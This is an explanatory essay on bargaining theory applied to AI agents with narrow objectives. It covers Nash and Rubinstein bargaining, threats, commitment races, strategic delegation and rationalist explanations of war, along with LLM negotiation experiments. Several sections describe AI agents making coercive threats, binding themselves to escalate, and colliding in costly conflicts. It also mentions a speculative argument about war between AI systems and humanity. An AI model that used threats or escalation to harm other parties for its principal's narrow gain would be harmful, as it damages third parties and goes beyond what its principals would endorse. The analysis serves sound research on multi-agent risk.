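# Bargaining and escalation by AI agents that optimise narrow objectives

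## What a bargaining problem is and how an AI agent comes to have a narrow objective

In bargaining, two or more parties decide how to share a gain that they can obtain only by agreeing. Economists developed the theory to describe employers and unions, buyers and sellers, and states, but the mathematics applies to any party that ranks outcomes and chooses among them. This includes AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal with little step-by-step direction from a person. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and agents with different principals will often have different aims.

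Two companies buy the same component. The manufacturer offers them a rebate of 10 (say, ten thousand euros) if they place one joint order and state in advance how they will divide the money. The companies delegate the negotiation to their purchasing agents, A and B. If the agents fail to agree, each company orders alone and gets no rebate.

Each agent has a payoff function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and tries to make that number as large as possible. For A, the number is the money that A's company receives. This is a narrow objective because it counts only the agent's own result on one measure and ignores everything else, including B's result. The disagreement point is what each side gets without a deal, here zero for both. The surplus is the two sides' total gain from a deal compared with the disagreement point, here 10.

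A move from no deal to a split of 3 and 3 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one side better off and none worse off. A further move to 6 and 4 is also a Pareto improvement. Once the agents have divided the whole 10, no Pareto improvement remains, because any gain for A is a loss for B. The case is therefore a mixed-motive interaction, in which interests partly agree (both companies gain from a deal) and partly conflict (each gains more from a larger share).

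To predict what two such agents will do, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Suppose that A and B each make one demand, simultaneously, and receive what they asked for only if the demands add up to 10 or less. If A demands 7 and B demands 3, neither can do better by changing its demand alone. B, for example, would get nothing by asking for 4 and less by asking for 2. The same holds for every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10. It also holds when both agents demand the full 10 and get nothing, since neither can gain by changing its demand while the other still demands 10. Equilibrium alone therefore does not determine how the agents divide the 10 or whether they reach a deal at all.

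### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed a way to single out one division. He listed conditions that a reasonable result should meet, rather than modelling offers and replies. Both sides should not prefer some other available outcome. Two sides in identical positions should gain equally. Removing options that the sides would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. Doubling all the numbers in one side's payoff function should not change it either, because those numbers have no natural unit. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

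In the rebate case, if A receives x, B receives 10 − x, and the quantity to maximise is x(10 − x). A split of 9 and 1 gives a product of 9, and a split of 7 and 3 gives 21. An even split gives the maximum, 25, so each company gets 5.

The solution does not always give both sides equal gains. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. At the solution, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5 (a product of 60). One of the goods Bill gives Jack is a ball worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. This lowers their total gain by one unit, but without money it is a way to let Jack gain more. If they could also pay each other, and utility were proportional to money, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9. Nash concluded that bargainers with a common medium of exchange should make the same money profit, which is why the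 rebate splits evenly.

Nash's result depends on the strong assumptions that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither side could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which rules out any threat beyond a refusal to deal. The conditions describe a reasonable bargain but do not show that two selfish agents would reach it.

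### Alternating offers

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of the bargaining process in 1982. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes it as a game in which the first agent proposes a split and the second either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. The agents keep alternating offers until one is accepted, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Each agent has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and a payoff one round later is worth only δ times as much to it as the same payoff now. A patient agent has a δ close to 1.

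Set the surplus to 1. Let x be the share that the first agent keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the second keeps when it proposes. The second agent will accept any offer worth at least as much as waiting one round and then keeping y, that is, at least δ2·y. The first agent has no reason to offer more than that. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, so:

x = 1 − δ2·y and y = 1 − δ1·x

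Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

With both discount factors at 0.9, this is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. In the rebate case, A proposes 5.26 for itself and 4.74 for B. If B refused, B could propose next and keep 5.26, but the one-round delay would reduce its value to 4.74. B has nothing to gain from refusing, and the agents agree in the first round.

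The split depends a good deal on how patient each agent is. If B's discount factor rises to 0.95 while A's stays at 0.9, A's share falls to about 3.45, even though A still moves first. If the two agents are equally patient and the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of moving first disappears and the split approaches 5 and 5. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved more generally that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks will break down.

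Rubinstein's model gives a single answer because it requires a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than an ordinary equilibrium: every announced plan must still be in the agent's interest when the time comes to carry it out. A could announce that it will refuse anything below 7, and in an ordinary equilibrium B might give in. Under the stricter requirement, B can ignore the announcement because A would lose money by refusing once B has offered 5.26.

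Fallback options show why the details of the procedure matter. Suppose that B could leave the talks and obtain 2 elsewhere. If an analyst enters that 2 as B's disagreement payoff, Nash's formula raises B's share from 5 to 6. In the alternating-offers model, where an agent may leave after refusing an offer, the option changes nothing, because B already expects 4.74 and would never use it. A fallback worth 6 would matter, and B would then get exactly 6. (An agent may also try to worsen the other side's disagreement point, which is one purpose of threats.)

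In the baseline case, where both sides have full information and neither can commit in advance, two selfish maximisers agree at once and waste nothing. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain threats or failure to agree.

There are exceptions even within these limits. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues note that if each round costs both sides the same small fixed amount, instead of discounting what they receive, there are many equilibria, some with refused offers. If the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both discount factors exceed 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1989) studied a wage negotiation in which a union chooses each period whether to strike. They found equilibria in which rational, fully informed parties settle only after several periods of strikes.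 These results show that costly delay is possible between such parties, but not that it must occur.

The result depends more on the ban on commitment. If A could bind itself to hold out for 7, B could do no better than take 3, and if B could bind itself first, the positions would reverse, so every split would again be possible. Binmore and his co-authors excluded commitment because, like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubted that bargainers can really bind themselves. Hammond and colleagues suggest that advanced AI systems may have new ways to make credible commitments, which would make the exclusion harder to defend for software.

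### Where a narrow objective comes from

A company rarely cares about only one number. It may also want to keep the other company as a partner, stay within the law, or finish by Friday. Its agent's objective can be much narrower, and this happens in broadly three ways.

The oldest way to give an agent a narrow objective is a utility function that a programmer writes by hand. A buyer's function might be v − p, where v is the value of the item to the buyer and p is the price. The program calculates this figure for each possible deal and follows a fixed rule for offers and concessions. Designers of negotiating software have used, for example, a rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen introduced in 1930. Under this rule, the side that would lose more if the negotiation failed should concede, because it is less willing to risk failure. If the protocol allows only concessions, two agents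 that both follow the rule end at the deal with the largest Nash product. Anyone who can read the code can see what the objective includes and what it leaves out.

A narrow objective can also come from the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions over many rounds and adjusts its behaviour towards those that earned more reward. Because the designer writes the reward and training produces the behaviour, the behaviour follows less directly from what the designer wrote than it does in a hand-written program, particularly when several agents learn at the same time. Hammond and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad result. Agents may also later meet partners they never trained with, and behaviour that earned a high reward with the old partners may do badly with the new ones.

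The third way is an instruction in a language model's prompt, the text that an operator gives the model before it starts work. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an older Google model, bargain over the price of an item. They instructed the seller to be strategic, aggressive, patient and rational, and told it that "your goal is to get the highest possible price for the item".

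This is the loosest of the three, because a prompted model keeps the dispositions it learned from human writing and later tuning, and these affect its behaviour alongside the instruction. Hammond and colleagues list vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking (treating every gain for the other side as a loss) among the dispositions that developers might try to reduce by changing data or training. Dispositions could also pull a model towards compromise that its prompt never asked for.

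Deng and colleagues saw the second kind of drift. In early trials, agents compromised on their minimum acceptable price and sometimes treated it as a target, although a sale at that price earns the seller nothing. The researchers added repeated instructions that the limit was absolute, which eliminated the behaviour except in very rare cases. But when the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's value, so that any deal meant a loss for at least one side, the agents still closed a deal in roughly 5% of conversations.

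Patience was similarly hard to set. The researchers described it to the agents in words instead of giving them a discount factor, then used Rubinstein's formula to infer the factor from the agreed prices. When both agents had full information and were told to be patient, the seller, who moved first, took about 63% of the surplus, which implies a discount factor of 0.59. When the prompt described busy agents that wanted to close quickly, the seller took about 78%, which implies 0.28. The factor fell as the theory predicts, but 0.59 is oddly low for patient agents. It means they treated a one-round delay as a loss of two-fifths of the deal, although nothing in the "patient" prompt penalised delay. The estimates also assume that the formula describes how the models bargain, which a roughly constant share of the surplus supports but cannot prove.

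When patient agents bargained without information about each other, average prices lay close to the midpoint between cost and value, within about 9% of the surplus. Deng and his co-authors read this as a sign that both agents were effective, but a learned habit of splitting the difference would produce much the same prices. A hand-written payoff function can be checked in the code, whereas the instruction given to a prompted model does not by itself reveal which payoff function, if any, the model's behaviour maximises.

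None of these routes requires a defect in the agent. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents can be well aligned with their principals and still conflict, because the principals' interests diverge. A and B could each serve its own company faithfully and still fail to claim the rebate.

### Threats, commitments and escalation

A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse. It need not involve hostility, and a refusal to deal is not in itself a threat. If B says it will order alone because another supplier is cheaper, it is describing its alternatives. A threat is a statement that one side will harm the other unless it complies, where carrying out the threat would also harm the side making it. B would be making a threat if it said it would get the manufacturer to cancel next year's rebate for both companies unless A accepts 3.

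A commitment is a binding and visible restriction on one's own later choices. For example, B's company might publish B's code, with a minimum share of 7 that nobody can change before the deadline. The restriction can influence A only if A can see it, and it isn't binding if B can quietly lift it. Commitments can also protect against threats. Hammond and colleagues compare a defensive commitment to a policy of refusing to negotiate with terrorists, which makes threats less worthwhile.

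Escalation is a series of moves that each increase the harm the conflict does to one or both sides. If A answers B's threat by withholding delivery data that both companies use, and B then shuts A's company out of a shared warehouse, the dispute has escalated, even if the agents later settle on 5 and 5. A count of completed deals will therefore miss the losses suffered before a settlement, which can be large.

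Mathematical models can establish what ideal maximisers would do under stated assumptions, and experiments with trained agents can establish what a known reward produces in a particular game. Negotiation tests and crisis simulations show how specific language models act under specific prompts. Records from shared software systems and markets show what happens when the losses are real, but the cause is usually less certain.

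## Why payoff maximisers make threats and commitments

In the alternating-offers model, two selfish agents with full information agree immediately if neither can commit itself in advance. Threats therefore need a further explanation. Nash's original solution ruled them out, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) let each side choose what would happen to the other if the talks failed.

### Nash's model of threats

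In the 1953 game, each side first chooses and announces a threat, an action it must carry out if there is no agreement. Both sides then state their demands, and if these are incompatible, both threats are carried out. The result of carrying out both threats replaces the old disagreement point, and the sides divide the surplus by the same formula as before.

In the rebate case, agents A and B each expect 5 of the 10. Suppose that A can withhold delivery data that both companies use, which would cost A's company 1 and B's company 5. If A binds itself to withhold the data whenever the talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −5). If A receives x, its gain over the new disagreement point is x + 1, and B's gain is (10 − x) + 5. The quantity to maximise is:

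(x + 1)(15 − x)

The maximum is at x = 7. A gets 7, B gets 3, and each is 8 better off than it would be after a breakdown. The companies keep sharing the data, so A has gained 2 from an action it never takes.

Because the companies can divide the money in any proportion, A's share is 5 plus half the difference between B's loss and A's loss. That difference is 4 here, so A gets 7. An action that cost each company 5 would leave A's share at 5, and one that cost A 5 and B only 1 would cut it to 3. If B could also bind itself to an action that cost B 2 and A 4, a breakdown would leave A with −5 and B with −7, and A's share would drop to 6. Each agent therefore has a reason to prepare for a conflict even though neither expects one.

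None of this requires hostility. Suppose A is unsure whether B will give in. A gets 7 if it makes the threat and B complies, −1 if B refuses and A follows through, and 5 if it makes no threat. On average, A does better by threatening as long as the chance of refusal is below one in four. A's narrow objective doesn't count the 5 that B's company would lose.

The same narrow objective also makes A's threat less credible. Once the talks have failed, A would have to pay 1 to hurt a company whose losses do not matter to it. B can foresee this and hold out for 5 as before. Nash's game avoids this problem by forcing each side to carry out its chosen threat, but outside the game A has to find some way to bind itself to doing so.

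### How giving up options can help

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would have left him $1,000 better off without the bet but would now leave him $4,000 worse off, so a seller who knows about the bet can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

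The buyer has given up only options he did not want to use, but he must make the loss visible and hard to undo. Schelling points out that the seller could find the third party and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party might well accept, since he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The bet therefore works best when the third party is difficult to reach. But if the buyer binds himself to a price below the seller's minimum, there will be no sale.

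Schelling argues that a party that would be worse off carrying out its threat needs something more to make the threat credible, such as a reputation at stake, a legal contract, or an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. An insurance company can threaten to sue after a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because its reputation will matter in many later cases.

Schelling also notes that a threat need not hurt the other side more than it hurts the side making it. The owner of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it. In Nash's model, such a threat would lower the owner's share, because the two sides commit to their threats but still bargain over the division, and the owner has more to lose if bargaining fails. Schelling's driver has committed to the demand as well, so the other driver only has to choose between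 giving way and crashing.

A party that faces threats can also benefit from giving up an option. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Victims could no longer pay legally, but pirates who knew about the law had less to gain from threatening them.

### A game of chicken

Suppose the two companies share a warehouse with one loading dock, and both agents want it for the same hour. Each agent can yield or insist. If both yield, they split the hour and gain 3 each. If only one insists, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both insist, their trucks block the dock and each loses 4. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after a contest in which two drivers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

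| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A insists | 5, 0 | −4, −4 |

Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 2 by insisting instead. There are two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields, but nothing in the game determines which agent gets the better role. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random with a fixed probability. Let p be the probability that B insists. A then expects:

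from yielding: 3(1 − p)

from insisting: 5(1 − p) − 4p

A will randomise only if insisting and yielding have the same expected payoff, which happens when B insists with probability 1/3. The game is symmetric, so A also insists with probability 1/3. The agents collide in 1/9 of plays, and each has an expected payoff of 2, which is 1 less than if both always yielded.

If A visibly commits to insisting, for example by installing a program that cannot yield, B gets 0 by yielding and −4 by insisting. B therefore yields, and A gets 5. B must learn of the commitment before it chooses. If B didn't know and kept insisting one time in three, A's expected payoff would be 2, the same as without the commitment, but the collision rate would rise from 1/9 to 1/3.

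### When both sides can commit

If both agents install such a program before either learns what the other has done, each gets −4. Schelling describes the same problem with two parties who bargain by letter. A letter binds its author once signed but doesn't affect the other party until it arrives, so both may sign incompatible offers and lose the sale. Schelling adds that a party known to be out of reach may have an advantage, because no message can deter it from committing. An agent could gain this advantage by visibly ceasing to read its messages.

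The economist Vincent Crawford modelled the problem formally in 1982. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, presented a simpler version and reproduced the main result. In the rebate case, each agent announces a demand. If the demands add up to more than 10, each agent either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. With probability q, an agent finds that backing down would cost it more than the whole rebate, so it has to stick. Otherwise backing down costs nothing. Each agent learns its own cost only after making its demand and never learns the other's. If both stick, they get nothing.

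For every q strictly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the agents make incompatible demands and the talks end in impasse with probability q². If q is below one-half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Each agent makes a high demand because it may be the only one that cannot back down. When q is below one-half, an agent is more likely to be the only one stuck than to be stuck along with the other. If q is 0.3, for example, the chance that A is stuck and B is free is 21%, while the chance that both are stuck is 9%. At higher values of q, making high demands can still be an equilibrium even when impasse is very likely. When q is 0.9, two rational agents can lose the rebate 81% of the time.

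Dutta then allowed intermediate costs of backing down and let both agents learn both costs, with a small error, before deciding whether to stick to their demands. A high demand then has a further drawback, because it makes the other side less likely to give in. If A holds out for 6, leaving 4 for B, B will refuse only when backing down costs it more than 4. If A holds out for 9, B will refuse at any cost above 1. Dutta showed that impasse disappears when both agents face the same uncertain cost, or when their costs are independent and sufficiently likely to be high.

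Other models make different assumptions about how long commitments last. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) studied commitments that lapse at random times. The bargainers commit to incompatible offers and wait until one commitment lapses, so they reach a deal, but late. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, found that when both sides are very unlikely to end up bound, the outcome approaches a general form of Nash's solution. The power to commit therefore does not always lead to impasse. The risk of impasse depends on how much a bargainer loses by backing down, how long the commitment lasts, and whether the other side can observe it.

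People in laboratories handle commitment better than these models might suggest. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, asked pairs of participants to divide 12 euros. One person proposed a split, and if the other refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but responders mostly committed to about half. When both participants could commit, their choices clustered more closely around an equal split. In late rounds, pairs in both of these versions lost almost nothing, whereas pairs without the option to commit still lost money through refusals.

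Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. An agent that maximises only its own money has neither, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same restraint from it. A language model might have absorbed such norms from human writing, but they would come from its training, not from the objective in its prompt.

### Commitment races

In the game of chicken, an agent gains by committing before the other does. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the blog post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this could push advanced AI systems to commit before they have thought enough. His argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the target to give in without retaliating. They also give in to credible threats, unless doing so would invite too many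 further threats. They disregard whether a threat was unfair because they consider only what follows from their present choice.

If both agents are payoff maximisers, the one that commits earlier can largely control what the later one does. Kokotajlo explains that "earlier" means having learned less about the other's commitments, regardless of clock time. An agent that keeps learning may discover a commitment to which its best response is to yield. Both agents would benefit if both took more time to think, but each has a reason to stop thinking before the other does.

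Agents that only mean to defend themselves can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's) that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

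In the rebate case, even a small difference between fairness rules can lead to incompatible claims. Suppose that tax rules prevent B's company from keeping more than 6 of the 10. Nash's solution is still 5 and 5, because the tax rules exclude only other divisions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution compares A's maximum of 10 with B's maximum of 6 and gives A 6.25 and B 3.75. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to Nash's, they claim 11.25 between them. Each will regard the other's claim as an attempt to take more than a fair share.

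There is some evidence that competing ideas of fairness make agreement harder for people too. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments in which Alvin Roth and his collaborators had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. In a typical pair, one person could win $5 and the other $20. Two natural standards were to split the tickets equally or to equalise expected winnings by giving the person with the smaller prize 80 tickets. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the experiment and treatment. Failures were especially common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard. Unlike agents that had locked in their standards, these participants could change their minds until the deadline.

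Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents might make dangerous commitments, because the pressure to commit acts on them before they have the knowledge they would need to see the danger and choose better ones. He also argues that even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, they might be more common among AI systems. An AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might have less reason to protect a reputation. These are conjectures about future systems. Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and said he was not certain that the problem was a big one.

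A more practical reply is to stop rewarding hasty commitments. Committing first helps an agent only if the other side gives way. Suppose that in the chicken game, B refuses with probability r to yield to an agent that has locked itself in. By committing, A then gets an average of 5 − 9r, which is better than the 3 it would get from mutual yielding only if r is below 2/9. B therefore does not have to refuse every time, and two agents that both follow this policy can still yield to each other and get 3 each.

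However, when A really has locked itself in, B gets −4 by refusing and 0 by yielding, so a pure payoff maximiser would abandon the policy. B therefore has to commit to the policy, and A has to learn of that commitment before moving. The two agents also have to agree on what counts as a hasty or unfair commitment, which was the source of the trouble in Kokotajlo's example.

Conditional commitments are another solution. A could bind itself to yield if B does the same, and otherwise remain free. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, built such a protocol for learning agents. Each agent proposes an action, and the proposals become binding only if everyone accepts the joint plan. No agent gains by rushing to commit first within the protocol, because none can bind itself or the others alone. The protocol does not help if an agent has already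 bound itself by some other means.

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, made a bolder claim about artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). It proposed that an agent could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim. The remaining proposal is meant to keep a small overlap between two commitments, such as the 1.25 in the rebate example, from causing a disaster, which would be useful even if the race continued.

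Hammond and colleagues suggest research into limiting agents' power to commit. They also warn that agents unable to make credible commitments may miss gains that both sides want, which would be a drawback of a general limit. A more selective limit would restrict irreversible threats but leave agents free to promise payment or delivery.

### Choosing an objective as a commitment

A principal can commit itself through its choice of agent, which economists call strategic delegation. Schelling had already noted that a negotiator with visible, inflexible instructions can be stronger than one with full authority, and that an agent's incentives may differ from the principal's. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied the idea to competing firms whose owners decide how to reward their managers.

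Suppose two firms choose how much to produce. The price would be 12 above cost if they produced nothing, and it falls by 1 with each unit either firm makes. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one owner visibly rewards its manager for sales as well as profit, with a bonus large enough to make the manager produce 6 units. The rival's best response is to cut back to 3. The first firm's profit rises to 18 and the rival's falls to 9, so the owner makes more profit by giving its manager a goal other than profit alone.

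The rival's owner can do the same. When both owners choose the bonuses that serve them best, each firm produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Both owners would earn more if their managers cared only about profit, but neither gains by switching back alone. Delegation can also soften competition. Fershtman and Judd found that firms competing on price can gain by discouraging their managers from pursuing sales, which keeps prices higher.

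In the loading-dock game, A's company could send an agent whose payoff function gives 1 point for insisting and 0 for yielding, whatever happens to the trucks. If B's agent can see this and is an ordinary maximiser, it yields, and A's company gets 5. If both companies send such agents, each company gets −4. The companies are therefore playing chicken themselves when they choose which agents to send.

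This extra stage can leave both companies worse off, even when they choose carefully and even though an insistent agent can give one of them an advantage. Suppose that they select their agents at the same time, and that two ordinary agents play the mixed equilibrium, worth 2 to each company. The choice of agent then also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each company sends the insistent agent with probability 3/7. Each company expects only about 1.14 instead of 2, and the trucks collide in about 22% of plays instead of 11%.

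Experiments support the view that committing helps a bargainer when only one side commits. Chlaß and Miettinen report that Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let participants bargain through delegates whose incentives the other side could see, and that sending a delegate helped whichever side did so. The design did not let both sides commit at once, so it could not show how often two tough delegates would deadlock.

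A company may also create a commitment without intending to. An agent that counts only the price of the current order will not respond if B threatens to end the companies' partnership. This may discourage B from making the threat. But B may not know what the agent ignores, or may carry out the threat anyway, and then A's company loses the partnership.

### Whether an AI's objective is easier to verify

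Much of the concern about AI commitments depends on the idea that software can prove its intentions better than a person can. Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI would be able to make credible commitments much more easily. A person who claims to be stubborn may be bluffing, whereas a program can be open to inspection, it does not get tired, and its owner can copy it exactly.

But publishing a program is not enough to convince B. B also needs to know that A's company is running the published program, that the company cannot replace it before the deadline, and that the program will insist when the time comes. B can check the last point by reading a short hand-written program, but not by reading a language model's prompt, because the model may not follow it. The agents that Deng and colleagues tested sometimes broke price limits that they had been instructed to treat as absolute.

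Software is also easy to change. Schelling's example of a strong agent is a buyer whose board of directors has set a fixed limit and cannot meet again for several months. A company that can rewrite its agent's prompt in seconds is not bound in this way. To make the limit believable, it would have to give up control of the agent until the deadline, perhaps by running it on a system that neither company can alter.

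Human resolve is sometimes easier to observe than the comparison assumes. Dutta describes a dispute in India between the government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When both sides made their demands, nobody knew which one the public would support. Neither side had to prove what it was thinking, because news coverage, polls and rallies later showed that Hazare would lose far more credibility by giving in than the government would. The government then backed down.

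Zhu and colleagues warn that revealing an agent's source code or its full strategy for making commitments may be impractical. A company that publishes its purchasing agent's code to prove it won't pay above a certain price may also expose the higher price it would be willing to pay. Their protocol avoids this problem by having agents reveal only a proposed action for the current situation.

Even so, a threat can work without proof. In the chicken game, B does better by yielding as soon as the probability that A will insist exceeds one-third, so an agent that sticks to its instructions 95% of the time is firm enough. If each side lost 40 instead of 4 in a collision, the threshold would fall to about 5%. B's company could estimate A's firmness by running the same model many times in copies of the dispute, if it knew roughly what instructions A had received. Because imperfect evidence can be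 enough to make an uncommitted opponent yield, both companies may be tempted to send agents that are firm enough to collide.

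## Why bargaining escalates or breaks down when a deal would be better for both

When two stubborn agents block the loading dock, both companies lose money that an agreement would have saved. Strikes, lawsuits and wars also cause both sides losses that they could have avoided by agreeing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. An answer must explain why they did not agree in advance on terms that would have spared them both those losses, because a leader's expectation of gaining from war does not explain this by itself.

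### The range of deals that beat fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. They can divide it in any proportion or fight over all of it. The fight could be a war between states or a lawsuit between companies. Fearon notes that economists' work on pre-trial bargaining follows the same logic. A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A therefore expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

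In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting reduces the two sides' payoffs by cA and cB, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is cA + cB, the total the two sides save by not fighting. A large difference in strength moves the range but does not remove it. If p were 0.8 and cA and cB were each 0.1, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, and B would still prefer a small share to a fight.

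This result requires that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. The sides may disagree about who would win, but each should realise that only one estimate of the odds can be correct and that some deal must therefore be better for both than fighting. Fearon found three explanations for why rational sides might still fail to reach a deal: private information combined with reasons to misrepresent it, an inability to commit to keeping a deal, and a prize that cannot be divided.

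### Private information

Now suppose that B does not know what fighting would cost A. The cost is 0.1 if A is tough and 0.4 if A is weak, so a tough A expects 0.5 from a fight and a weak A only 0.2. B makes a single offer, and the two sides fight if A refuses. (Assume that A accepts an offer that is exactly as good as fighting.)

B can offer 0.5, which A always accepts, and keep the other 0.5. It can also offer 0.2. A weak A accepts this and leaves B with 0.8, but a tough A fights and leaves B with 0.3. If t is the probability that A is tough, the low offer gives B an average of:

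0.8(1 − t) + 0.3t = 0.8 − 0.5t

This is more than 0.5 whenever t is below 0.6. If t is one-half, B makes the low offer, expects 0.55, and fights half the time. B accepts the risk of fighting in return for a chance of a larger share, so a fight can happen even though B has not miscalculated.

A cannot solve the problem by announcing its cost to B. If A were weak, it would still claim to be tough, because being believed would raise its share from 0.2 to 0.5. Fearon proved for a similar model that announcements that have no direct effect on payoffs do not change the risk of war, provided that the side making the demand does not choose it at random.

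His example is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Actions such as mobilising troops can be more convincing, because a weak side would hesitate to take them. But they are often convincing only because they create a real risk of war. In the example above, even that risk would not distinguish a tough A from a weak one. If A could obtain an offer of 0.5 by running a risk r of a fight, a weak A would expect 0.5 − 0.3r, which is more than 0.2 unless the fight is certain.

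Sides may also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be strong, and if Japan had explained its plans in detail, it would have helped Russia defend itself.

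Software agents may be able to prove private facts to each other, which these governments could not do. Hammond and colleagues describe proposals for agents to do this on condition that disclosure does not leave them worse off. For example, B could promise 0.55 to any A that proves its cost is 0.1, and offer 0.2 otherwise. A tough A would gain 0.05 by disclosing, and B would keep 0.45 instead of the 0.3 it gets from fighting. But B would have to bind itself to the promise, because once it knew that A was tough it would prefer to offer only 0.5.

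Such proof is easier for some facts than for others. A's code might show which payoff function it uses, but what a lawsuit would cost A's company depends on its legal budget and its customers. Hammond and colleagues also note that these bargaining failures come from strategic incentives, so making agents more capable does not remove them by default.

The problem may be worse between people and advanced AI systems. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems' capabilities are hard for people to measure and their inner workings hard to interpret, and that the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. His argument concerns future systems with broadly human abilities and conflicting goals. Two copies of one model might agree more easily on who would win a dispute, but they could still hide what their principals would accept.

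### Why better procedures cannot rescue every trade

In the tough-or-weak case, a rule that always gave A 0.6 would prevent every fight. It would satisfy A whether A was tough or weak, and would leave B with 0.4, which is more than B expects from fighting. But B does better by gambling when it can make a final offer.

In many negotiations, no procedure can guarantee every deal that would benefit both sides. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. It assumes that each value could lie anywhere within a range and that the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile. It proves that no procedure can then secure every worthwhile trade if participation is voluntary and no outsider contributes money.

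A buyer that values an item highly will understate that value unless being honest earns it enough of the gain from trade, and a seller that values the item little will overstate its value for the same reason. A procedure that secured every worthwhile trade would have to pay the two of them more in total than the trades produce.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an item are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible procedure then completes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Both sides can achieve this by naming a price at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. If the item is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the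 buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 0.2.

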